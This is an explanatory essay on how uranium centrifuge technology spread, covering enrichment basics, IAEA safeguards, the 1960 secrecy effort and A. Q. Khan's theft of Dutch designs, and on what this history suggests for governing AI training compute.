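# The spread of uranium centrifuges as a precedent for the spread of AI capabilities

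## Uranium enrichment, nuclear safeguards and AI training: the terms needed

The gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube that separates uranium isotopes in gas form. Power companies depend on it for reactor fuel, but governments can also use it to make the explosive material for nuclear weapons. From the 1970s onwards, the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Governments responded by requiring export approval for more goods and giving international inspectors wider rights. This history is relevant to which controls still work when a dangerous technology becomes easier to develop. The same question arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling.

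### Fissile material as the main obstacle

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, and bomb makers have used two kinds. Uranium-235 is an isotope that makes up 0.72% of natural uranium. Plutonium-239 forms inside nuclear reactors, and chemists must extract it from the used fuel. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp call producing such material the most difficult step in building a weapon (Physics Today, 2008).

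The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent far more on producing uranium and plutonium than on designing the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, cost $1.19 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or about 4% of the total. The material therefore cost about twenty times as much as the design work. The gap would probably be smaller for a later state, since the United States paid for several production methods at once without knowing which would succeed, but even a far thriftier programme would have spent most of its money on the plants.

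The Americans also had less doubt about bomb design, at least for uranium. They tested a plutonium device in New Mexico in July 1945, but they dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing its design.

Later cases support the same conclusion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) draws on historical studies of weapons programmes to argue that access to design information has often not been enough for a state to get the bomb. A state also needs fissile material and engineers with tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice and that drawings and manuals do not convey. Because a state can hold a design for years without having a weapon, governments put most of their effort into monitoring fissile material and the plants that make it.

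### Enrichment and separative work

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Fuel for most power reactors contains a few per cent uranium-235 (3.5% is typical), while weapons-grade uranium contains 90% or more. Uranium-235 and the much more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them using their slight difference in weight. A single machine separates only a little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. Uranium enters as feed and leaves as enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails.

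Separative work is the standard measure of the effort a plant expends on this sorting. It does not measure energy use, and two plants can use very different amounts of electricity to do the same separative work. The physicist Paul Dirac gave each stream of uranium a value per kilogram that depends only on its mixture of isotopes. The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the stream gets closer to being purely one isotope or the other. Analysts calculate separative work by multiplying each stream's value by its mass, adding the results for product and tails, and subtracting the result for the feed. The unit is the kilogram, known in this context as the separative work unit, and a plant's capacity is the number of units it can deliver in a year. Because the measure does not depend on a plant's design, analysts can use it to compare very different plants.

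Most of the separative work needed to enrich natural uranium to 90% goes into raising it from 0.72% to 3.5%, although the percentages make this look like a small first step. The reason is the amount of uranium-238 that has to be removed. A tonne of natural uranium holds about 7 kilograms of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. If a plant could keep all of the uranium-235, it would have to remove roughly 800 kilograms of uranium-238 to reach reactor grade, and only about 200 more to reach weapons grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 to the tails, but most of the work still comes in the first stage. By the estimate in Physics Today, a state that starts from reactor-grade stock can make weapons material about three times faster than one that starts from natural uranium.

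The same centrifuges can therefore enrich uranium to 3.5% for reactor fuel or, if the operators keep going, to 90% for weapons. The quantities increase the risk, since a large power reactor consumes more than twenty tonnes of low-enriched fuel a year, while a bomb takes tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate in Physics Today that a centrifuge plant big enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Using a declared, peaceful plant in this way before other states can react is called breakout.

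Cost also doesn't give outsiders a reliable way to tell a fuel programme from a weapons programme. A country might build its own enrichment plant for peaceful reasons even though buying enrichment abroad is often cheaper, because enrichment is a small part of the price of nuclear power. According to Physics Today, a country that paid three times the market rate for home-made enrichment would add less than 10% to the final cost of its nuclear electricity, and a government might reasonably accept that as insurance against a supplier cutting it off.

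### Gaseous diffusion at Oak Ridge

Gaseous diffusion was the first industrial method of separating uranium isotopes, and its scale set early expectations about who could enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's official history, *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, describes how the Oak Ridge plant worked. Pumps drove uranium hexafluoride, a gas, into vessels with a porous barrier inside. Molecules carrying uranium-235 are slightly lighter and passed through the barrier slightly more often. The slightly enriched gas went up the cascade to the next stage, and the depleted gas went back down. Each stage enriched the gas so little that the plant needed thousands of them.

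Builders broke ground for the process buildings in September 1943, before the project had a working barrier. The scientists chose a type in January 1944, but the problem looked close to solved only late that year. President Roosevelt had approved the plant on an estimate of $100 million, and it cost about $500 million. Construction had started with the power station, partly because generating equipment took so long to deliver and partly because the government could sell the station to the regional electricity authority if diffusion failed.

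The finished K-25 consisted of 54 connected four-storey buildings in a U shape about half a mile long. They covered almost 2 million square feet (some 180,000 square metres), which matches the 44 acres given in the National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The same source lists K-25 as the largest building in the world at the time. The Department of Energy puts the workforce at 12,000 and the National Park Service at more than 10,000 at the height of operations in 1945, but the K-25 Atomic History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* puts peak employment at just over 25,000 in May 1945. The higher number probably includes construction workers, since crews were still finishing the plant that year as it came into production section by section.

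Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, its peak month, according to *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, in which the physicist Cameron Reed checked wartime records. That is an average of 269 megawatts, or about 0.9% of national generation. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project's administrative district, wrote in his memoirs that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of all the electric power generated in the United States, and a government booklet repeated the claim. He may have been thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier, because Oak Ridge's full capacity of 310 megawatts equalled about an eighth of that utility's. Y-12, a separate plant that sorted isotopes with magnets, accounted for 200 of those megawatts. K-25 therefore accounted for only part of the remaining 110, less than its reputation suggests.

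A diffusion plant was expensive and hard to hide. Such plants had hundreds or thousands of large compressors and drew around 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, according to Physics Today. Diffusion became the only enrichment method that the United States used during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also built diffusion plants. While enrichment required a plant of this kind, its cost kept most states from trying and its size made those that tried easy to detect. The centrifuge, which needs a small fraction of the power, removed much of that protection.

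### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections before 1991

Despite the expense and visibility, governments soon worried that nuclear weapons would spread. About a dozen countries considered or pursued them from the 1950s onwards, and in March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making adviser Longview Philanthropy, describes in the magazine Asterisk how the prospect of this spread drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership. That partnership led to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

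The treaty is a bargain between nuclear-weapon states and all other parties. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone else, and the other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for cooperation in developing it, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty does not ban enrichment, so a government can build an enrichment plant, declare it, and stay within the rules while it acquires most of what a bomb programme would need.

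The treaty gained members slowly at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes, including India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa, stayed out for many years. Robichaud likens the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Almost every state is now a member, but many members think the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments. Wood, Glaser and Kemp noted in Physics Today in 2008 that none of the original nuclear-weapon states had disarmed and that help with peaceful technology had fallen short. As a result, many governments that opposed nuclear weapons also resented the system of control. This resentment makes the system harder to strengthen, because most additions need the consent of the states they would bind.

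Article III of the treaty imposes two duties. Each state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all of its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that this material stays in peaceful use. In addition, no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce fissile material, unless safeguards apply to the material involved. The treaty did not say which equipment met that description, and supplier states later listed it in what they called the trigger list.

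Safeguarding "all" material went much further than earlier practice, under which inspectors followed particular deliveries. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) covered only items that a state had received under an agreement with safeguards attached, items that it had volunteered for inspection, and material that came out of either. A reactor that a country built alone and did not volunteer was not covered. The core text dealt with reactors and left the rules for other kinds of plant for later.

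The treaty's system kept some of the earlier working methods, which resemble a financial audit. The state kept records of its nuclear material and reported receipts, transfers and losses. The IAEA reviewed the design of each plant, audited the records and checked the quantities on site. Its rules limited inspections to the minimum needed, barred inspectors from operating any equipment, and required an explicit decision by its governing board before it could ask a state to halt a plant.

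The treaty's safeguards agreements gave inspectors no good way to find material that a state had left out of its declaration. The obligation covered all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors worked from the state's own declaration, and their routine visits took them to agreed points inside declared facilities. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that the IAEA could impose no conditions beyond those that states had willingly accepted. Inspectors could notice a shortfall in the accounts of a known plant, but they had no accounts to audit for an undeclared one. This remained the basic arrangement until after the 1991 Gulf War, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme discredited it.

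Even at declared sites, safeguards do not physically prevent cheating. Physics Today describes their premise as deterrence through timely detection. A state that expects to be discovered early enough for others to intervene has less reason to cheat. Safeguards therefore depend on the delay between the first sign of cheating and a finished weapon, and anything that shortens this delay weakens them, even if the rules stay the same.

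### Training compute, model weights and algorithmic efficiency

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train a network, developers run large quantities of text, images or other data through it, and a training procedure alters the numbers step by step until the network performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of times the network goes through the data. According to Sastry and colleagues, the largest training runs often use thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a heavy demand for power.

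Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model or copy it for someone else at almost no cost. Running a model takes far less computation than training it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so a user with moderate expertise and modest hardware can get the result of the training without paying for it.

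Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a given level of performance needs. It rises when researchers find better network designs or training methods. For example, Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models, used amounts of data and compute similar to those already available but got much better performance from them. Developers can use such a gain to reach the same performance with less compute, or higher performance with the same compute. Over time, a capability that only a few rich developers can afford at first comes within reach of people with much less compute.

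Several writers on AI governance have compared training with enrichment. Robichaud, in Asterisk, treats computing resources as the likely counterpart of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the scarce input that limits everything else. He also recalls that OpenAI's founders argued in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Sastry and colleagues make the most detailed comparison. They mainly compare making chips from raw materials to mining and milling ore into uranium concentrate, and using computation to train a model to enriching the concentrate into fuel or weapons material. They add that a chip might be better compared to a centrifuge, since it does the processing, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Under either comparison, they see a case for tracking advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, with unique identifiers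 and inspections, as the IAEA and national authorities track uranium.

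## What the gas centrifuge changed

The gas centrifuge can do the separative work of a diffusion plant in buildings that look like ordinary workshops. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Scott Kemp as writing that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and Kemp thought that in 2014 it might cost as little as $20 million. The K-25 diffusion plant cost $500 million in wartime dollars but had a much larger output, so the two prices are not directly comparable. A government that wants only a few weapons, however, does not need that much output.

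### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas inside a closed tube called a rotor. The spin presses the gas towards the wall, while the random motion of the molecules spreads it back through the tube. When the two effects balance, the gas holds slightly more of the heavier uranium-238 near the wall and slightly more uranium-235 near the axis. Dairies use the same principle to separate cream from milk, as the Department of Energy notes in *Centrifuges*, a page of its history of the Manhattan Project.

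The centrifuge multiplies this small difference by circulating the gas along the tube, so that the streams near the axis and the wall flow in opposite directions and exchange molecules. Uranium-235 builds up at one end and uranium-238 at the other, making the difference between the ends much larger than the difference between the axis and the wall. Operators draw an enriched stream from one end and a depleted stream from the other.

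A centrifuge's output depends most on the speed of its rotor wall. Dirac calculated the most separative work that a single centrifuge could do in a year. This limit rises in proportion to the rotor's length but with the fourth power of its wall speed, so doubling the speed raises the limit sixteenfold. Real machines fall short of the limit, and their output rises roughly with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed gives about four times the output. That is still more than doubling the length would give, but speed is harder to increase because a rotor that spins too fast bursts. The highest safe speed depends on how strong the rotor's material is for its weight.

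Engineers had much less room to improve diffusion than the centrifuge. The gain from diffusion depends on the ratio between the weights of the two kinds of molecule (352 and 349 units), which is fixed. Even a perfect barrier enriches the gas by a factor of only about 1.004 at each stage. In a centrifuge, the gain depends on the difference between the weights and on the speed, so engineers can raise it by building faster rotors. Typical centrifuges reach factors of 1.2 to 1.5.

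Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 4% for reactor fuel takes about 7 steps with centrifuges, which multiply the share by 1.3 at each step, and about 440 with diffusion, which multiplies it by 1.004. These counts assume that every step in a plant multiplies the share by the same factor, so the number of steps is roughly ln(total gain) / ln(gain per step), where ln is the natural logarithm. The total gain is 5.7, so the counts are 1.74 / 0.262 for centrifuges and 1.74 / 0.004 for diffusion.

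Real plants need about twice as many steps, roughly 14 for centrifuges and 880 for gaseous diffusion, so the ratio between the two technologies stays the same. The factors of 1.3 and 1.004 compare a step's enriched stream with its depleted stream. The gas entering the step is about halfway between the two, so each step enriches it by only about half the full gain.

A centrifuge plant needs few stages but many machines. One centrifuge handles very little gas, so each stage has many working side by side. In 1960, George Kolstad, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear programme after the war, described a plant of 10,000 centrifuges to a congressional committee. But the machines are identical, so a team can perfect one, build more, and add capacity a little at a time. A diffusion plant, by contrast, needs hundreds of stages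 before it produces any reactor-grade uranium.

### From Beams to Zippe, 1934 to 1960

In 1919, soon after experiments confirmed that isotopes exist, physicists proposed separating them by centrifuge. Researchers in several countries tried and failed for more than a decade because heat from the surroundings set up currents in the gas that remixed the isotopes. In 1934, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated the isotopes of chlorine by spinning the rotor in a vacuum, which insulated it from that heat.

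The American bomb programme at first favoured the centrifuge, which in 1941 received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012). British scientists doubted that industry could make such precise machines in quantity, but an American committee reported in November 1941 that the centrifuge looked practical and was further along than diffusion. In early 1942 planners recommended a pilot plant with 24 machines. The chemist Harold Urey, who led the work at Columbia University, estimated that producing a kilogram of very pure uranium-235 a day would take 40,000 to 50,000 centrifuges, and producing 100 grams a day would take 6,000. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, offered to deliver 1,000 a month, starting six months after an order.

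By the autumn of 1942 these estimates had proved far too optimistic. According to the Department of Energy, Beams's experimental machine achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, and the smaller plant now looked likely to need as many as 25,000 centrifuges. At the rate Westinghouse promised, an order placed that November would not have been complete until about June 1945. The company's full-scale machine shook violently at certain speeds, its seals leaked, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. On 12 November 1942 the committee in charge decided to build full-scale plants using diffusion and magnets instead. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ended support for the centrifuge in January 1944.

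Kemp has argued that the machine would have worked at the time. In a 2012 article that Wellerstein summarises, he traced the later improvements to engineering solutions that mostly dated from around 1900 and concluded that Beams's team had never developed its design as far as it could go. Wellerstein adds that the Manhattan Project tried many methods but gave each one to a single laboratory, so nobody else could correct its mistakes. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't show that Groves chose badly, because he needed a plant within three years and the people who did solve the problem took several years.

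After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on uranium enrichment, among them Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. Progress was slow at first. A former prisoner who had worked on the project in the late 1940s told American intelligence that one of the Germans there did not expect the centrifuge ever to reach industrial use. By the early 1950s, however, Steenbeck and Zippe had changed how the rotor was supported, how it balanced itself and how the motor drove it. They also used a short tube, which did less separative work than a long one but was much simpler to build and ran reliably.

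Meanwhile, the United States had lost interest in centrifuges. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes how American officials, who had working diffusion plants, concluded that centrifuges could not compete with them. They reconsidered after spies reported on the Soviet work. The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, and in early 1957 the AEC brought him to Washington, where he gave a full briefing. From 1958 to 1960 he rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia, where Beams had worked on his own centrifuge. The project and its progress reports were open. The United States had thus recovered the technology it had abandoned, and published a good deal about it, before its officials decided that it was dangerous.

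### Fast breakout and hidden plants

Safeguards aim to detect cheating early enough for other governments to step in. Wood, Glaser and Kemp argued in 2008 that the centrifuge undermines this aim in two ways.

The first problem is that centrifuges make breakout fast. A centrifuge plant has few stages and holds very little gas, so the cascade adjusts quickly when its operators change what they feed into it. They can put reactor-grade uranium back through the same machines and begin producing highly enriched uranium within days. They can also rearrange the pipework first, which takes longer to start but uses the machines more efficiently. A diffusion plant, with gas spread through thousands of stages, takes much longer to adjust. Kolstad told Congress in 1960 that 10,000 centrifuges could make either reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on the plumbing.

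Inspectors can visit a centrifuge plant regularly, find its accounts in order, and still give too little warning of a move to produce weapons material. A state with a large stock of low-enriched uranium gas has already done most of the separative work for a weapon. Wood, Glaser and Kemp therefore proposed that operators store their enriched uranium away from the plant and convert it to an oxide, which they could not feed straight back into the machines. This helps only with small plants, because a large one could enrich natural uranium to weapons grade before other governments reacted. The commercial plants with the best economic justification are therefore also the hardest to make safe in this way.

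The second problem is that a state can build a centrifuge plant in secret. A centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square metre of floor, roughly as much as a building used for catering, while a diffusion plant draws about 10,000. Infrared cameras that could detect the waste heat of a diffusion plant therefore cannot pick out a centrifuge plant. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant also run below atmospheric pressure, so very little uranium leaks out, and instruments cannot detect it more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors could confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they could not search a whole country for hidden plants.

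American intelligence once found a diffusion plant through its electricity supply. In a case Wellerstein retells, a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the inside of a power station near Sverdlovsk. Over several months, CIA analysts matched the switching board in the picture to known users of electricity. They could not account for a large amount of the power, which led them to a plant they had not known about. The same method would probably miss a centrifuge plant, because its electricity use would not stand out from that of ordinary factories.

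As early as 1961, A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, studied how inspectors might enforce a ban on making weapons material and rated the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant as "very poor". Wood, Glaser and Kemp reached much the same view in 2008. Because a hidden plant needs uranium hexafluoride, they proposed that inspectors follow the gas from the factories that make it, which had received little attention until then. A state could respond by building a hidden factory for the gas as well, but it would then have two plants to conceal.

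A state could also combine the two methods by diverting low-enriched uranium from a declared plant and enriching it to weapons grade at a hidden one. Inspectors might notice the missing material, so a declared plant's uranium accounts still matter even though they cannot rule out a secret plant.

### The American forecasts of 1960 and 1964

In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission asked which countries could build a centrifuge plant, and how soon. The answers stayed secret for decades. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the declassified papers in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

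One AEC official thought that 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills. The agency's staff judged the centrifuge "slightly more attractive" to a state that wanted weapons than the other route to a bomb, a reactor that makes plutonium. Reactors had a proven record, but they needed more specialised equipment, more workers and more uranium, and they were hard to hide.

Analysts at Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, made the detailed forecasts. In February 1960 they sorted countries into three classes by industrial development and estimated how long each would need. They concluded that a small secret plant for a few weapons "would not be too difficult" to build. It would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. Their colleagues revised the forecasts in 1964.

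| Class of country | Examples in 1960 | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast, without knowledge of American work | 1964 forecast, with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years, with some imported equipment |
| Z: little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help from a class X country | Could not do it | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

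Class Y countries would have to import some equipment in either case. In 1960 the analysts also expected class Z countries to have trouble keeping a plant completely secret, since they would depend on foreigners. A summary of the 1964 study, which the AEC sent to the White House in 1965, stated that physically hiding the plants "should present no problem". The 1964 study listed Pakistan as an example of class Z. Pakistan later built a plant with the help of designs that A. Q. Khan stole from the Netherlands.

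Between the two studies, the AEC paid Union Carbide to build a centrifuge based on the Soviet design and connect several machines in a cascade. Because the 1960 analysts had found no sign that anyone had run even two connected centrifuges, AEC staff wanted to know how hard the job would be for others, and were not seeking a pilot plant. According to Kemp, as quoted by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the machine, learned to make every component itself, and ran a cascade at 80% efficiency within 15 months.

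That result seems hard to reconcile with a forecast of eight years for West Germany. The team had advantages that most governments lacked, including Zippe's results from Virginia and a company that already knew more about enrichment than almost anyone. It also built only a working cascade, while the forecasts covered a complete plant and the uranium it had to produce. Even so, a small group needed little more than a year to solve what the 1960 analysts had identified as an important unsolved problem. The remaining work mostly required time and industrial effort, which a determined state could supply.

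The 1964 revision also estimated how much knowledge of American work would help. Some knowledge of it would save a class X country three years and a class Y country two, while a class Z country could not succeed without it. The 1960 forecasts resemble the 1964 figures for countries with that knowledge, perhaps because the earlier analysts had assumed that others would learn what was already public. If the estimates were right, secrecy could delay an industrial state by a few years and could stop a poor one if nobody helped it. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) disputes the claim about poor states, arguing from the history of twenty countries that nearly every state could build the basic machine without foreign help.

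### The attempt to make the centrifuge secret

The United States had already tried once to keep centrifuges from another country. In 1954 Brazil wanted to buy three low-capacity machines from a West German firm. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and occupation law tightly limited enrichment work. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) recounts how the State Department had the sale blocked as "contrary to U.S. interests", although the machines would have needed many years to make enough uranium for a bomb. The block lasted only as long as the occupation, and a few years later Brazil bought the centrifuges.

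By 1960 the AEC considered the German programme the largest and most complete in the world. That programme and much of the Dutch work were unclassified. American secrecy would achieve little while German universities and companies published their results and the companies could sell machines. The AEC therefore wanted West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research, and Secretary of State Christian Herter pushed for this.

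Several officials doubted this could work. Arthur Hartman of the State Department warned that a secret German nuclear project would raise "terrible problems", because other countries would suspect the Germans of working on a bomb. He also expected German industry to see secrecy as an American trick to keep a monopoly on reactor fuel. He would have preferred a plant under international control, or joint European research. Karl Carstens, a senior official in the German Foreign Ministry, also worried about suspicion. West Germany had given up the right to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Western European Union, a defence alliance, and he thought secret research might look like a breach of that promise. He suggested asking scientists to regulate themselves. Herter called the position "weak".

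American officials travelled to Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found more agreement than they had expected. All three governments accepted that the technology could spread nuclear weapons, but each government's decision on classification depended on the others'. Under German law, Bonn could not classify information that the British or the Dutch left open. The British had already classified their own research, but they pointed out that a country could probably build a crude, inefficient cascade from published sources.

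Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, gave the best argument for secrecy. He told the Americans that the Germans had published widely on how gas flows in a centrifuge and even on cascades, but had not released the practical know-how for building the machines. Secrecy could still protect that know-how. The AEC's guide to what each government should classify covered new and improved machines and the design of cascades and plants, but not information that was already public.

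In August a trade publication accurately reported the secret talks, and the Germans were furious. One of their diplomats remarked that if this was what the Americans called classification, his government might be better off without it. On 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* put the story on their front pages, with headlines about a cheap atomic bomb. The effort to keep the technology secret had drawn worldwide attention to its importance. Two days later the German government confirmed that it would classify new work, and it blamed the decision on American suggestions. The Dutch followed in early 1961.

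The result became known as the gentleman's agreement. It was unwritten, and the Germans later resisted American attempts to formalize it. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, had asked in August 1960 how much of a secret remained if the Soviet Union already had the machine. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, thought it might be almost impossible to keep the technology under control, since a country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges whenever it chose. He still believed it was "worth trying", and that secrecy and export controls could contain the technology for a while.

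Classification probably delayed the spread of the best machines. By the end of 1966 no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for diffusion, so few people knew the most advanced American designs. An AEC task force endorsed the arrangement around January 1967, but it conceded that a country could still make "significant progress" from unclassified information. Wellerstein sees a deeper weakness. The decisive ideas had come from foreigners working abroad, so the United States had never held the secret it was trying to keep. The agreement also left the know-how with everyone who worked on centrifuges in three European countries, and about fifteen years after the governments reached it, those workers included Khan.

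## How centrifuge designs and parts spread, 1974 to 2004

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry from 1972 to 1975 and went home with its designs and a list of its suppliers. Pakistan used both to build an enrichment plant. From the 1980s on, Khan and his business partners offered the same technology to other governments, and in 2004 he confessed to supplying Iran, North Korea and Libya. Many of the companies that made the parts broke no law, and the officials who might have stopped the trade usually saw only a small part of it.

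### Khan's access to the Urenco designs

Khan worked on centrifuges for Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded to supply fuel for their power stations. According to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, he came to Europe to study in 1961 and finished a doctorate in Belgium in 1972. His supervisor then recommended him to FDO, an engineering firm that did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. His task there was to strengthen the metal parts so that the centrifuges could spin faster.

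FDO obtained a limited security clearance for Khan, partly because he had lived in Europe for years and officials believed his wife was Dutch. She was a South African with a British passport. The clearance did not cover Urenco's plant at Almelo, but Khan visited it within a week of starting work and went back repeatedly with his employer's consent. Staff treated the plant's strict security rules casually. In late 1974 the plant's managers asked Khan, who spoke several languages, to translate German design documents, including those for the most advanced centrifuge of the time. He had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days.

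Nobody has found evidence that Pakistan planted Khan. According to the BBC journalist Gordon Corera's account in *The nuclear shopping-mall*, Khan became a spy only after he had settled in Europe, and Pakistan's defeat in its 1971 war with India affected him deeply. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services, and was told to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more.

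Dutch intelligence began monitoring A. Q. Khan soon after he started work at FDO, because he asked technical questions that had little to do with his own projects. Frits Veerman, an FDO photographer whom Khan had asked for pictures of the centrifuges, has said that he warned his superiors in 1975. That October, FDO moved Khan away from enrichment at the insistence of the Dutch authorities, after he had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a trade show in Switzerland. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December. He took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005).

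The supplier list may have mattered as much as the drawings. The secrecy that Washington arranged with the Germans and the Dutch in 1960 was meant to protect practical knowledge of how to build centrifuges. Khan had some of that knowledge, but Pakistan had little of the industry needed to apply it. With the list, Pakistan could buy parts from firms that had already learned to make them.

American intelligence officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep watching him. Laufer dates two such occasions to the late 1970s and early 1980s, but Breivik and Toft's account implies that the first came while Khan was still at FDO. The timing matters because an arrest might have kept the designs in Europe if it had come before December 1975, but after that it could only have punished him.

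### The Dutch inquiry

The Dutch government took several years to explain the loss to its partners. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked the prime minister why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach. According to Hansard (1980), the parliamentary record, she replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities, and that she could not discuss its findings. Hansard also records that the Dutch government sent a report to its own parliament on 29 February and told the British it deeply regretted what had happened.

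The published report could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power, but it found it plausible that Pakistan had gained from him. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, part of a Dutch history of nuclear power, describes the version that parliament received as heavily edited. That version omitted that Khan could have copied an even more advanced experimental design, which officials had known since July 1979. The omission came to light only when a Dutch radio programme obtained the secret text in January 2005, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. The ministries published the original that December, as openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* records.

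Prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because they had no prospect of extraditing Khan. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. He appealed, and in 1985 the case collapsed because nobody had properly served him with the summons. The government decided not to try again, and Khan cited the dismissal as proof of his innocence. He visited the Netherlands repeatedly during the 1980s without being stopped. Intelligence officials have said this was because the CIA still wanted to follow his movements and contacts.

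### Why European firms could sell to Pakistan

Pakistan started buying from Urenco's Dutch suppliers in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him a laboratory, independent of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, to work only on enrichment. It later became Khan Research Laboratories. The laboratory had plenty of money but no domestic industry to draw on, so it had to import materials, components and machine tools.

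The largest known Dutch sale was of unfinished rotor tubes. Breivik and Toft report 6,200 tubes from two companies. *The Khan Affair*, a 1980 cable from the US Embassy in The Hague to Washington, gives 6,500, citing the Dutch government's report to parliament. Dutch officials had asked the companies not to deliver the tubes but had no specific ban to invoke. The companies shipped them because the order was too valuable to lose, even at the risk of a quarrel with their government.

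Such sales were often legal because most Western governments required export approval for centrifuges and their major parts, but not for the basic components that went into them. General industrial equipment such as pumps, valves and power supplies was also exempt because many factories use it. An official who checked such an order against a control list would often have found none of the items listed. The concern was the buyer, but the official had no legal ground for refusing a particular buyer.

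Pakistan was breaking no treaty. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no duty to refrain from making weapons material or to let inspectors into its centrifuge plants. A European government that wanted to stop the trade had to act against its own companies, and it had weak laws and a commercial reason to hesitate. Breivik and Toft found the same pattern in most of the European firms that sold to Pakistan, some of which were partly state-owned. FDO was one of the sellers, and the attachments to the Dutch inquiry include a summary of its deals with Pakistan, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a collection of documents released under freedom of information law.

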